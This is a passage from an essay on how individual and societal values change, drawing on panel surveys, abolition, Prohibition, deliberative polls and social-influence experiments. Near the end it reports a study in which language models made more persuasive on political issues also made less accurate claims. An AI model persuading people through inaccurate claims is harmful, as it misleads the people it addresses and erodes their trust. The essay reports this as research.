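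Anchoring also supports Dewey and Callard only in part, because they had in mind people who try something, judge how it went and come to value it for good reasons. The students with high social security numbers did none of that when they formed their prices, yet they then stayed consistent with them. People can evidently form a preference on the spot and stick to it without a good reason.

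## How much people and populations change their values

The woman with the inheritance reversed her ranking over 25 years, but the experiments on bets, noises and kidneys lasted a couple of weeks at most. Panel surveys follow people for much longer than the experiments did, asking them the same questions every year or two. Most questions are about attitudes, values and habits, so the answers measure preferences only indirectly.

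### Changes that last and changes that don't

Someone who answers a survey question differently after two years may have changed her mind for good, or she may go back to her old answer next time. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tried to separate these cases in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. They used the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of adults in the United States three times each, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They analysed 183 questions on subjects such as abortion, race, trust and how often people go to bars.

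Researchers have compared two models of how a person's survey answers change over time. In the "active updating" model, each answer starts from the previous one, so a change lasts until something else alters it. In the "settled dispositions" model, a person has a fixed baseline, and passing influences push their answers above or below it. Suppose a man rates his support for a policy at 2 out of 5 in 2006 and at 4 in 2008. Under the first model, the best guess for 2010 is 4. Under the second, it is 3, the average of his two answers, because both are equally good evidence of his baseline.

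The test estimates how much weight the more recent answer deserves:

predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

The weight φ is 0.5 if people only waver around a baseline, and it rises towards 1 if their changes last. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and α is the same for everybody.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the 183 questions, or about 40%. They found some for the other 108, but φ was below 0.6 for most questions. The question of whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape showed more updating than most. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them were wavering, about half, or 129, would repeat their new answer in the third interview. But 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey took the extra 18 as their evidence of lasting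 change. The number who changed for good is probably about twice that, or 37, because half of the other 220 would have repeated their new answer by chance, bringing the total to 147. Those 37 people are still less than 2% of the sample.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley tested the same questions with a method that fits all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They analysed each group of people separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and group. The settled model fitted better in 71% of these and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions favoured updating in all three groups, all about behaviour: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars. Some changes in behaviour may last because a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it,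 and someone who starts going to a bar may make friends there who expect to see her again.

Neither method counts a shift that everybody shares as updating. If every American moved one point towards supporting a policy, α would rise and φ would stay the same. The results therefore show that few people permanently changed their views relative to others, which is weaker than showing that few people changed their views.

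### Longer periods

Four years is also a short time to look for changes in values. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used longer panels, some spanning decades, and found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions. The changes were small, about 0.07 standard deviations per decade. On a seven-point scale where people typically differ from the average by 1.5 points, that is about a tenth of a point.

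Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, combined these data into 609 questions from five countries. They set aside noise and passing moods, then divided the remaining variation into stable differences between people and lasting changes within them. Lasting changes made up about 9% of this variation for the median question and at most 26% for any question. The questions with the most change tended to be about things that had changed, such as a person's finances or a particular political leader. Answers about gender roles and civil liberties showed very little lasting change. But the stable differences include the effects of everything that happened to people before their first interview, so the 9% doesn't measure how much adult life matters.

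Younger adults change their values more than older adults do. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) compared how 1,599 Dutch people ranked nine values at the start and end of a 12-year period. The average correlation between a person's two rankings was 0.61, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.64 for baby boomers and 0.48 for millennials, the youngest group, who came to care more about security and less about excitement. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found that people's values in Germany kept changing up to the age of 40. With age, people cared more about order, family and helping others, and less about success and power. The woman who preferred touring at 25 and saving at 50 changed in the usual direction, but more than most people do.

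People are poor judges of how their own preferences have changed. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* (Driebe, Stern and colleagues, 2023) compares what 204 participants in a speed-dating study said they wanted in a partner with what they said 13 years later. How much someone valued a trait relative to other participants was moderately stable, with an average correlation of 0.42. But the changes people thought they had made correlated at only 0.20 with the changes in their ratings.

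### Risk and patience

Economists often treat a person's attitudes to risk and delay as constants, so evidence about these attitudes is particularly relevant to the view that tastes are fixed. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking and retested some of them six months later. People's descriptions of how much risk they take were fairly stable, but their choices in gambling tasks were less stable. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues studied longer periods in *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (2017), using German and Dutch panels. They found that people become steadily less willing to take risks until about 65, after which the decline slows. A woman can therefore be more willing to take risks than most people her age at both 25 and 50, and still be more cautious at 50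 than she was at 25.

Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger measured patience by offering about 1,400 people choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, and repeated this over two years. *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (2015) reports that the group was as patient on average at the end as at the start. Individuals' answers were also fairly consistent, but some people changed considerably, with no clear connection to changes in their circumstances. This is hard to explain on Stigler and Becker's view, which would look for the cause in prices, skills or income. Much of the change may be noise, though, since people can give contradictory answers about the same bet within an hour.

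### Expecting to stay the same

People may underestimate how much they will change, even if they change only a little. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme. Some described how they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how they would change over the next ten. The study compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, which cover the same decade of life. People predicted less change in their personalities, values and preferences, such as their favourite food and music, than people ten years older remembered.

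The illusion could also lead people to overpay. In another experiment, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier.

The design's weakness is that the 30-year-olds and the 40-year-olds are different people. The older group may have lived through a more eventful decade, or may exaggerate how much they have changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that the study relied on memories where it needed data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues did check the memories against an American survey that measured 3,808 adults' personalities twice, about ten years apart. The two measurements agreed at 0.52 on a scale where 1 means no change. In their own sample, the figure was 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between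 present and predicted personality. This suggests that the memories were about right and the predictions were wrong. But two tests taken ten years apart also differ because of measurement error, which matters less when someone rates her present and future selves in one sitting. Real change was therefore probably smaller than the 0.52 implies, and so was the error in people's predictions.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a different objection, which the science writer David Berreby reported. Suppose a woman has a 30% chance of changing each of five favourites. Her best prediction for each is that it will stay the same, so she makes no mistake in predicting no changes. Yet people like her will later report 1.5 changes on average, and she has an 83% chance of at least one.

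This probably explains part of the result for preferences. Quoidbach and colleagues collected answers on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different" and reduced them to "same" or "different". With the full scale, the standardised effect was 0.06 instead of 0.19. Ellenberg's objection doesn't apply to another of their surveys, in which 1,163 people said how much they had changed or would change overall. The results showed the same pattern.

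More recently, in *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026), Wright, Krämer and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime. The respondents rated personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else. Data on 166,971 people showed that traits change about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. People seem to underestimate some kinds of personal change, though it is less clear how much they underestimate changes in what they want. This gives Aneri, who is choosing between the police and conservation work, a reason to trust surveys of former recruits over her own sense of who she will be.

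### New people instead of new minds

A society can change its values even if none of its members do. Suppose that in the country that flooded a valley for electricity, 30% of adults would rather have the valley back, and nobody ever changes their mind. Every ten years, 15 of every 100 adults die and 15 young people replace them. If 20% of those who die want the valley back and 80% of the young do, support for restoring it rises by 9 percentage points a decade and reaches 75% after fifty years.

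Replacement is slow, so the speed of a change is a clue to its cause. Kiley and Vaisey attribute the growth in American support for legalising marijuana mainly to replacement, because their test found little updating on that question. But Gallup polls recorded a rise in support from 36% in 2005 to 51% in 2014, which is faster than replacement could easily produce. Many people probably moved in the same direction at the same time, a kind of change that Kiley and Vaisey's test can't detect.

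### East Germans and the state

Germany's division put people with a common history under two economic systems for four decades. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln used this to study whether living under a system changes what people want from it. They analyzed survey answers from 1997 and 2002 about who should provide for people who are unemployed, ill, old or in need of care, with options ranging from "only the state" to "only private forces".

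East Germans wanted a larger role for the state than West Germans with similar incomes and circumstances. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived longest under communism. It was shrinking, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years. They attributed about a third of this convergence to older people dying and younger people replacing them, and about two-thirds to individuals changing their views.

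The forecast is rough because it extends a trend between only two surveys. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) showed that the two parts of Germany already differed before the division, for example in the size of the working class, and that millions of people left the East before the Berlin Wall was built. Some of the original gap may therefore have had other causes. This is less of a problem for the evidence that East Germans later changed their views. But they may have changed them because they learned how a market economy works, which would be a belief-driven change.

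### Same-sex marriage in the United States

In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from about 11% in 1988 to about 35% in 2006. Dawn Baunach's *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage* (2011) attributes about two-thirds of this rise to people changing their minds and one-third to younger generations replacing older ones. The estimate compares people born in the same years across surveys. If people born in the 1950s are more supportive in the later survey, some of them must have changed their minds. Any change that remains after adding up the shifts within each generation comes from the different mix of generations.

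The panel data are consistent with this. Answers to all six of Kiley and Vaisey's questions about gay rights showed lasting change, which they connect with the issue's public prominence and leading politicians' changes of position. People often gave more personal reasons for changing their minds. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 14% of Americans said they had come round to supporting same-sex marriage, and about a third of those said it was because they knew someone who was gay.

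Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage was 27% in 1996 and 60% in 2015, shortly before the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide. Support reached 71% in 2022 and was 68% in May 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025. Three years is too short for generational replacement to explain much of that fall, so some people evidently turned against same-sex marriage, though some supporters may have stopped calling themselves Republicans.

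### Separate evidence for people and societies

Much of the change in both of these cases came from adults, but both involved upheavals or years of public argument. Nothing comparable happened on most of the questions in the panels, and few people changed their answers permanently. Adults' answers therefore give only limited support to the process view of individuals. The evidence for it is stronger among young people, who are still choosing careers, partners and places to live. The view is also supported by the finding that changes in what people do tend to last longer than changes in what they say they think. For example, the man who took up cycling to work is more likely to keep his new aim if he has bought a bicycle.

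Defenders of fixed tastes can cite the small size of the changes as support. They can attribute the larger changes to new information, as with the East Germans, or to new circumstances. Jacobs (2016) notes in *Accounting for Changing Tastes* that such an explanation is always available. The panels can't rule it out because they record people's answers but seldom their reasons for changing them.

Applying the process view to a whole society requires further evidence. In the valley example, public opinion reverses in fifty years without any citizen reconsidering their view. The old keep theirs until they die, and the young may have adopted theirs from teachers and friends with as little thought as their grandparents gave to theirs. To show that the society revised its values through experience or argument, we would have to find out why the young differ. They might have seen what the dam did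 to the valley, or they might only have grown up with plenty of electricity and taken it for granted.

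## Whether argument and institutions lead to agreement

Knight thought it mattered a great deal whether citizens had reasoned their way to a new opinion or just picked it up. He liked to describe democracy as "government by discussion", a phrase the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot had used in 1872. Buchanan pointed out in 1954 that this implies citizens can change their values while they are deciding. If so, a method that takes citizens' rankings as given and combines them, as in Arrow's theorem, leaves out the most important part of the process.

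Knight defined discussion strictly, as a joint search for the best answer to a question, in which nobody knows at the start what the answer will be. An advertiser or a campaigner already knows which answer he wants and looks for words that will produce it. Knight thought this was closer to force than to discussion, and that real discussion was rare even among academics. So when public opinion changes after a debate, the cause may be discussion or this kind of persuasion.

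Mill thought discussion also needs experience to draw on. In *On Liberty* (1859), he called for "different experiments of living", in which people try unusual ways of life and others can see how they turn out. His own upbringing had been one, as his father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good, and trained him to analyse arguments and work for reform. At 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at once. He realised that he wouldn't, and he was miserable for months. Reading Wordsworth helped, and he concluded that Bentham had neglected the cultivation of feeling.

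Elizabeth Anderson reads this episode in Mill's life as a test that Bentham's theory failed. It was a rather poor test, since there was no similar child raised on poetry to compare him with, and a follower of Bentham could blame Mill's father's methods and keep the theory. Societies that experiment have the same difficulty, because they usually try something once, while much else is changing, and then argue about what happened.

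### Who took part in the argument over slavery

During the nineteenth century, a nearly worldwide consensus formed that people have a right not to be enslaved, as Anderson noted in *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013). She thinks that argument among the powerful contributed little to this consensus, even though the abolition of slavery looks like the best example of people arguing their way to agreement.

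White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we would like them to treat us. Slaveholders accepted the rule, but proslavery ministers replied that it required a master to treat his slaves as he would reasonably wish to be treated if he were a slave, just as it required a judge to sentence a thief fairly but did not require him to let the thief go. Abolitionists also said that all people are equal before God, and their opponents answered that this equality had no bearing on rank in this world. Adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fitted together did not help either, because many white abolitionists shared their opponents' racist and biblical premises, and slavery fitted those premises well enough.

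Anderson attributes the change to resistance by enslaved people, who petitioned, escaped, testified, went on strike and rebelled. A man with enough power over others can ignore their claims and easily take their obedience as a sign that they are content or unfit for freedom. Resistance removes that evidence and forces him to deal with their demands. At Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans, led by the Baptist deacon Samuel Sharpe, stopped work and demanded wages. The colonial authorities crushed the revolt and executed more than 300 people. Less than two years later, Parliament passed an act to abolish slavery in most of the empire. Parliament's recent reform of its own elections and antislavery petitions signed by over a million Britons also contributed, so the timing alone is weak evidence of the revolt's effect.

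Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, argues that societies can discover better norms by reducing bias and by trying experiments in living. Emancipation involved both. Every society that abolished slavery had to try out some system of free labour, and people disagreed about what they were testing. Planters wanted to know whether freed people would go on producing sugar without the whip. In Jamaica many of them left the estates to farm their own plots, and sugar output fell, so the experiment failed by the planters' measure but succeeded for people who wanted to live without a master.

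Britain first made freed people work for their old masters as "apprentices", and paid the slave-owners £20 million, more than a third of the government's annual budget. *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* reports that apprentices who heard about the money thought it had bought their freedom, and told a preacher that the King had freed them. Apprenticeship ended in 1838, two years early, after protests in the colonies and Britain. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson argues that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States won more freedom by contesting the terms of their work than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have given them.

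This history supports the process view in one respect, because the conclusion people reached depended on who could take part and what they did. But a defender of ideal reflection can accept nearly all of this history, since an ideal reflector would have the kind of information that enslaved people gave in their testimony. Anderson may therefore have shown only that real reflection goes wrong when it leaves people out. Her case also covers only one institution, and people at the bottom of other societies resisted for centuries without changing many minds.

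In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown argued that abolition could easily not have happened. Enslaved people fought slavery in many civilisations, but a lasting movement to ban it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. If abolition had been inevitable, Brown would expect several such movements to have started independently. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because mass petitions and cheap newspapers were fairly new, and once Britain was using its navy and treaties against the slave trade, other countries had less chance to develop their own movements independently. Britain's influence also makes the later consensus weaker evidence of convergence, because many governments adopted an answer that had started in one place, some of them under pressure.

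### How the United States banned alcohol and changed its mind

Americans banned alcohol nationwide, in one of the largest experiments in living of the twentieth century, and later repealed the ban. Protestant churches, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union and the Anti-Saloon League had campaigned against alcohol for decades, largely because drinking men wasted their wages and harmed their families. The League supported any candidate who voted for a ban, even if he drank. A federal income tax, introduced in 1913, made the government less dependent on taxing liquor. War with Germany then turned people against the brewers, many of whom had German names, and gave the country a reason to save grain.

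Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917, and three-quarters of the 48 states had ratified it by January 1919. From January 1920 nobody could legally make, sell or transport intoxicating drinks, although drinking them was still legal.

The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel later used records of deaths, arrests and mental-hospital admissions to estimate how much people drank. They found that consumption first fell to about 30% of its level before the ban, then rose to 60–70% of it over the next several years. The ban therefore reduced drinking, but it also brought smuggling, bribery, poisonous spirits and gang murders on a scale few of its supporters had expected.

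Rich businessmen such as Pierre du Pont financed the campaign to repeal Prohibition, partly in the hope that liquor taxes would replace income taxes. Pauline Sabin, a Republican organiser, had supported the ban for the sake of her two sons. In 1929 she founded a women's organisation to end it, because she thought their generation was learning to despise the law. John D. Rockefeller Jr. never drank, and his family had given a good deal of money to the Anti-Saloon League. In 1932 he announced his support for repeal, though he still wanted people to drink less.

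Sabin and Rockefeller seem to have changed their minds because they learned that prohibition wasn't achieving what they wanted. Their goals were much the same as before. Defenders of fixed tastes and of ideal reflection can both accept this explanation. But by 1932 the Depression had also left the government short of revenue and millions of people out of work. Nobody knows how many voters had learned something about prohibition and how many mostly wanted the tax revenue and jobs that repeal might bring.

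The rules for changing the constitution nearly prevented the repeal of Prohibition. An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so any 13 states could have blocked it. Morris Sheppard, a senator who had sponsored the Eighteenth Amendment, said in 1930 that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. He had some reason for confidence, because rural districts, where support for the ban was strongest, were overrepresented in the state legislatures.

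In February 1933, Congress bypassed the state legislatures by sending the repeal amendment to specially elected state conventions, a method the Constitution allows but that Congress had never used before and has not used since. Most candidates for the conventions declared in advance how they would vote, which turned the elections into something like a referendum, and nearly three-quarters of voters backed repeal. Utah became the thirty-sixth state to ratify the Twenty-first Amendment on 5 December 1933. If Congress had sent the amendment to the legislatures, the ban might have lasted years longer, even though citizens held the same opinions.

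The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that institutions do more than add up preferences. They include rules about who may speak, what counts as evidence and who settles a dispute, and even everyday conversations have such rules. Institutions also have to keep the rules stable enough for people to make plans, while still letting them change. In 1925, during Prohibition, a brewer deciding whether to sell his copper vats could not have planned ahead if voters had been able to amend the constitution every year.

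None of this produced agreement about alcohol. The Twenty-first Amendment lets each state keep its own ban, Mississippi did so until 1966, and some counties are still dry. The constitution kept Prohibition in place long enough for Americans to judge it, and then let them repeal it. The citizens who flooded the valley also had time to judge their decision, but they had no way to undo it.

### What a weekend of discussion changes

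Prohibition is a single case, complicated by a war and a depression. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to study discussion by itself. Researchers question a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with a moderator, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the original questions again in private. Nobody asks them to reach a common decision.

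Discussion can remove a circle in the majority's preferences, like the one in Ann, Bob and Carol's vote on the dam, without changing anyone's favourite option. The options can be ordered by size, from large dam to small dam to no dam. Ann and Bob each like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Carol doesn't fit this pattern, because she wants no dam but prefers a large one to a small one. If the others persuade her that a small dam would at least spare part of the valley, she will rank the small dam second and the large one last. All three will still have different favourites, but the small dam will beat each of the other options by two votes to one.

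Economists call rankings like these "single-peaked". List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measured how close groups come to single-peaked rankings by finding the order of options that fits the most people's rankings and calculating the share of people it fits. For Ann, Bob and Carol, the share rises from two-thirds to 100%. The researchers used nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues, with 132 to 343 people in each poll.

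| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Some | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| A lot | 3 | 75% | 74% |

The rows aren't comparable because the well-known issues had only three options each, so the share can hardly fall below two-thirds. Within the rows, discussion clearly helped on the less familiar issues. The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, came when people around New Haven, Connecticut, discussed whether towns should share their tax revenue. An experiment within that poll makes it fairly clear that discussion caused the rise. Half the participants discussed taxes first and half discussed the local airport first, and in each group the rise on taxes came largely or entirely in the period when it discussed taxes.

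Participants mostly did not come to agree about what to do. Agreement on a first choice rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell on average. In one poll for a Texas electricity company, the number of people whose first choice was wind or solar power fell from 103 to 65, while the number who put saving energy first rose from 25 to 115. First choices were more evenly spread than before. But participants agreed more about what they disagreed about, as the share whose preferences fitted one common ordering of the options rose from 41% to 56%.

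The rise was 15 percentage points among participants who knew more at the end and 5 among the rest, which suggests that learning contributed to it. However, they may have learned the order from the organisers. A briefing paper that describes coal as cheap and dirty and wind as clean and expensive prompts readers to weigh cost against the environment. People who had written their own briefing might have argued instead about who owns the power stations.

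More familiar disputes are a harder test of whether argument leads to agreement. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report on America in One Room, an event in Dallas in September 2019. There, 523 registered voters completed a long weekend of discussion, while another 844 people answered the same questions without attending. Of the 47 proposals, 26 divided Republicans and Democrats sharply. There was good reason to expect discussion to deepen these divisions, because people tend to look for faults in arguments they dislike and accept the ones they like.

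The parties' average positions moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to accept fewer refugees fell from 65% before the weekend to 34% afterwards. Democrats also moved against the cut, with opposition rising from 58% to 75%, so the gap shrank only because Republicans moved further. On some economic proposals, Democrats moved more.

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) questioned the participants again ten months later. They combined the answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

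| | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All five areas | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the shift in policy views had faded, and the lasting effect seemed to disappear when Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with people who hadn't attended. But shortly before the 2020 election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the comparison group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged with politics. Some of the gap probably existed from the start, since participants were already slightly more liberal and better educated, but such differences didn't explain all of it in a statistical model.

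In a smaller poll of 175 Pennsylvanians in June 2025 (Helena, *America in One Room*), some participants again moved toward the other party's positions. Votebeat (2025) reports that Democrats' support for requiring voters to show photo ID, obtained with proof of citizenship, rose from under half to 57%. It is too early to say how long such changes last.

Someone who holds the ideal-reflection view could say that these people came closest to knowing what they wanted on the Sunday afternoon, before they returned to a nasty election campaign. Fishkin and colleagues similarly argue that a government seeking considered advice can use the answers from the end of the weekend, even if they later fade. That is a fair way to take advice, but the fading counts against the hope that a society will reach settled values through reflection, because the participants had weighed both sides and most of their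 new views still didn't last ten months. Dewey would probably not have been surprised, since the participants had argued about refugees but hadn't lived with the results of any new policy.

Everyone in Dallas also read the same papers and heard the same experts. When people discuss politics at home, they mostly talk to people like themselves, which can have the opposite effect. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had 63 people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions. People from Boulder, a liberal city, talked only to each other, as did people from conservative Colorado Springs. Each city's groups became more united and more extreme, so the two cities ended up further apart.

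An AI system can now do some of the moderator's work. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked small groups of people in Britain to write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and offered the one with the widest predicted support. The model then revised the statement using members' criticisms. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points.

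That model is now old, and newer ones can change opinions in less welcome ways. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could persuade nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Knight would have recognised the difference between the two projects, but a survey that recorded only people's opinions before and after might not show it, since in both cases a machine had brought people closer to a statement it had written.

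### The same start and different endings

If a society's conclusions depend on reasons, several copies of it should reach roughly the same conclusions. Nobody can copy a society, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did something similar with a music website in 2006. The site offered 48 songs by unknown bands, and more than 14,000 people, most of them young, listened and downloaded the ones they liked. Some visitors chose without knowing what anybody else had chosen. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the download counts started at zero.

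One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, came 26th among visitors who chose independently. In the eight worlds where people could see each other's choices, it came first in one and 40th in another. Quality still had some effect, because the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well. But a song in the top five among independent visitors had only about an even chance of making the top five in one of these worlds.

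Salganik and Watts later deceived visitors by inverting the rankings, so that the least popular songs appeared at the top. Most songs continued to do well or badly according to their false position, although the very best ones gradually climbed back. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall. Some shared taste seems to counteract the accidents of history, but it is weak in the middle of the range, where most of the songs are.

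Michael Macy and colleagues used the same design for politics in 2019. They asked more than 2,000 Democrats and Republicans about issues that the parties hadn't yet taken sides on, such as whether to use AI to detect online blackmail. In two groups, people answered independently. In the other eight, they could see which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree with each statement. Early answers set off cascades, so a position that became Democratic in one group could become Republican in another. Someone who saw only the final answers would have found two parties with firm, opposed views, and might well have looked for deep principles to explain them.

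These experiments are strong evidence that groups can form their preferences in an order-dependent way, as the woman did with her two books. They are much weaker evidence against ideal reflection, because nobody in them argued for anything and participants had little at stake when they downloaded something or clicked on an unfamiliar issue. A defender of ideal reflection would count copying the crowd as an error that reflection is supposed to remove. But the experiments do undermine the common inference that a large group has found something out because its members have come to agree.

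The small groups in deliberative polls come closer to the test we need. Each has different members and hears different chance remarks, so if such accidents made groups diverge, people's views should become more like those of others in their group. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls and found only a slight tendency for this to happen, and no regular move towards extremes. This gives some support to the ideal-reflection view, but the groups shared briefing papers, heard the same experts, and met for only a few days. A fair test would let groups choose their own experts, keep them separate for ten years, and then compare their views. Countries roughly meet these conditions, but their starting points differ.

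### Agreement, or a way to live without it

Yudkowsky hoped that if people knew more and had "grown up farther together", enough of their wishes would agree to guide a superintelligent AI. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) calls the general idea behind this hope, that reasonable people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would all arrive at the same values, the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". The paper compares it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Geometers can replace Euclid's axiom and still get a consistent geometry, which works well on some surfaces and badly on others. The paper proposes to drop the axiom of convergence and see what theory results.

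They take their picture of progress from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared it to sewing together a large quilt of many colours rather than to seeing something true and deep more clearly. Conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold together different communities that keep their own values. People can obey a ruling they think is wrong because they accept the judge's authority, because the police will enforce it, because the system suits them in other ways, or because they have always done so. None of these reasons requires them to change their minds about the question itself.

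This describes the end of Prohibition well. Americans in 1933 didn't agree about whether drinking was wrong, but they found an arrangement that let Mississippi stay dry while New York reopened its bars. The description also fits the deliberative polls on electricity, where people left with a clearer understanding of what they disagreed about and a better chance of avoiding votes in which every option loses to some other option. Leibo and colleagues say that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think, and there is plenty of evidence that people can talk for years and stay divided.

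Still, persistent disagreement in actual societies doesn't refute the axiom, which is about ideal conditions that no society has met. Leibo and colleagues more or less accept this, since they present their starting point as a choice and judge it by how useful it is. They also allow that better information and argument can settle some disputes, while others come from incompatible ways of life and need managing. Their theory gives little help in telling the two apart, and they doubt that people can reliably distinguish the rules that matter for cooperation from those that are merely customary where they grew up. In 1919 the quarrel over alcohol looked like a clash between two ways of life, but it turned out to depend partly on what a ban would do, which was a factual question.

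Slavery is a harder case for the view that institutions can manage disagreement without resolving it. For forty years before the Civil War, American politicians managed their disagreement about slavery with considerable skill. Under the Missouri Compromise of 1820, Congress admitted one slave state and one free state together and drew a line across the western territories to keep the peace. The arrangement allowed people with incompatible values to live under one government, but it did so by leaving enslaved people out of the negotiations.

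Leibo and colleagues could answer that a settlement which silences millions of people is poorly made, and that this one eventually collapsed. They want many centres of authority so that no single group can dominate. But the antebellum United States had many centres of authority, and several of them were slave states. To say who should have been included in the negotiations, we need at least one value that doesn't depend on what the people already included can agree to.

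## What makes a revision better rather than merely later

A cult recruit and someone who slowly gives up hope both form new preferences by living and choosing, but those preferences are not better just because they are newer. The process view therefore needs a way to tell learning from drift, damage and manipulation. Regret is an obvious candidate, since people often take it as a sign that they chose badly.

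### Regret and its absence

Suppose the woman with the inheritance spent it on touring and regrets it at 50. Perhaps the manager had hidden the band's debts from her, and she would have saved the money if she had known. Her regret is then good evidence of a mistake, because touring was the wrong choice even by the standards she held at 25.

Or perhaps touring was just as she expected, but she has since come to care more about security. In that case we can infer from her regret that her values have changed, but not which values were right. At 25 she could have been equally sorry to foresee how cautious she would become.

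Or she may have met a drummer on tour and had a daughter with him. She is just as poor, but she doesn't regret the tour, because without it her daughter wouldn't exist. Her gladness is easy to mistake for evidence that she chose well.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examined the mistake of concluding that a choice is right because one will later be glad of it. One evening she was deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, and she worked because she realised she would be glad the next day. That seems sensible, but a 14-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby can reason in the same way, since she will love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks the girl should wait, because if she did she would get a better education and be a better mother.

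Both arguments seem to rely on the principle that if a person can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when she will be no worse at judging, she should have it now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs. Someone who knows that tomorrow's inspection will convince her that a bridge is unsafe should stay off it today. But the facts about the bridge are the same on both days, whereas the people someone loves can change. A mother can reasonably prefer the life that contains her son because she loves him. At 14 she had no son to love, so she didn't yet have that reason.

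The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would love the child she had later. Harman agrees that this shows the reasoning is faulty, but she doesn't think it explains why. Someone might still conclude that both options are reasonable because the girl will be happy with either, but Harman thinks having the baby at 14 would be unreasonable.

Harman's more controversial example is a couple who can give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they don't, he may well grow up happy, with friends and interests he owes to his deafness, and all three may be glad of the choice. Harman still thinks they should choose the implant, because she believes that deafness takes more from a life than it adds. Many deaf people disagree. Her main argument doesn't depend on this example, but both examples require a way to judge which choice is better other than asking people afterwards. *Transformative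 Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) discusses the related worry that parents are unreliable witnesses about parenthood because they are glad their children exist. Aneri should be similarly careful with surveys of contented police officers, since some may be glad they joined because they met their spouses at work.

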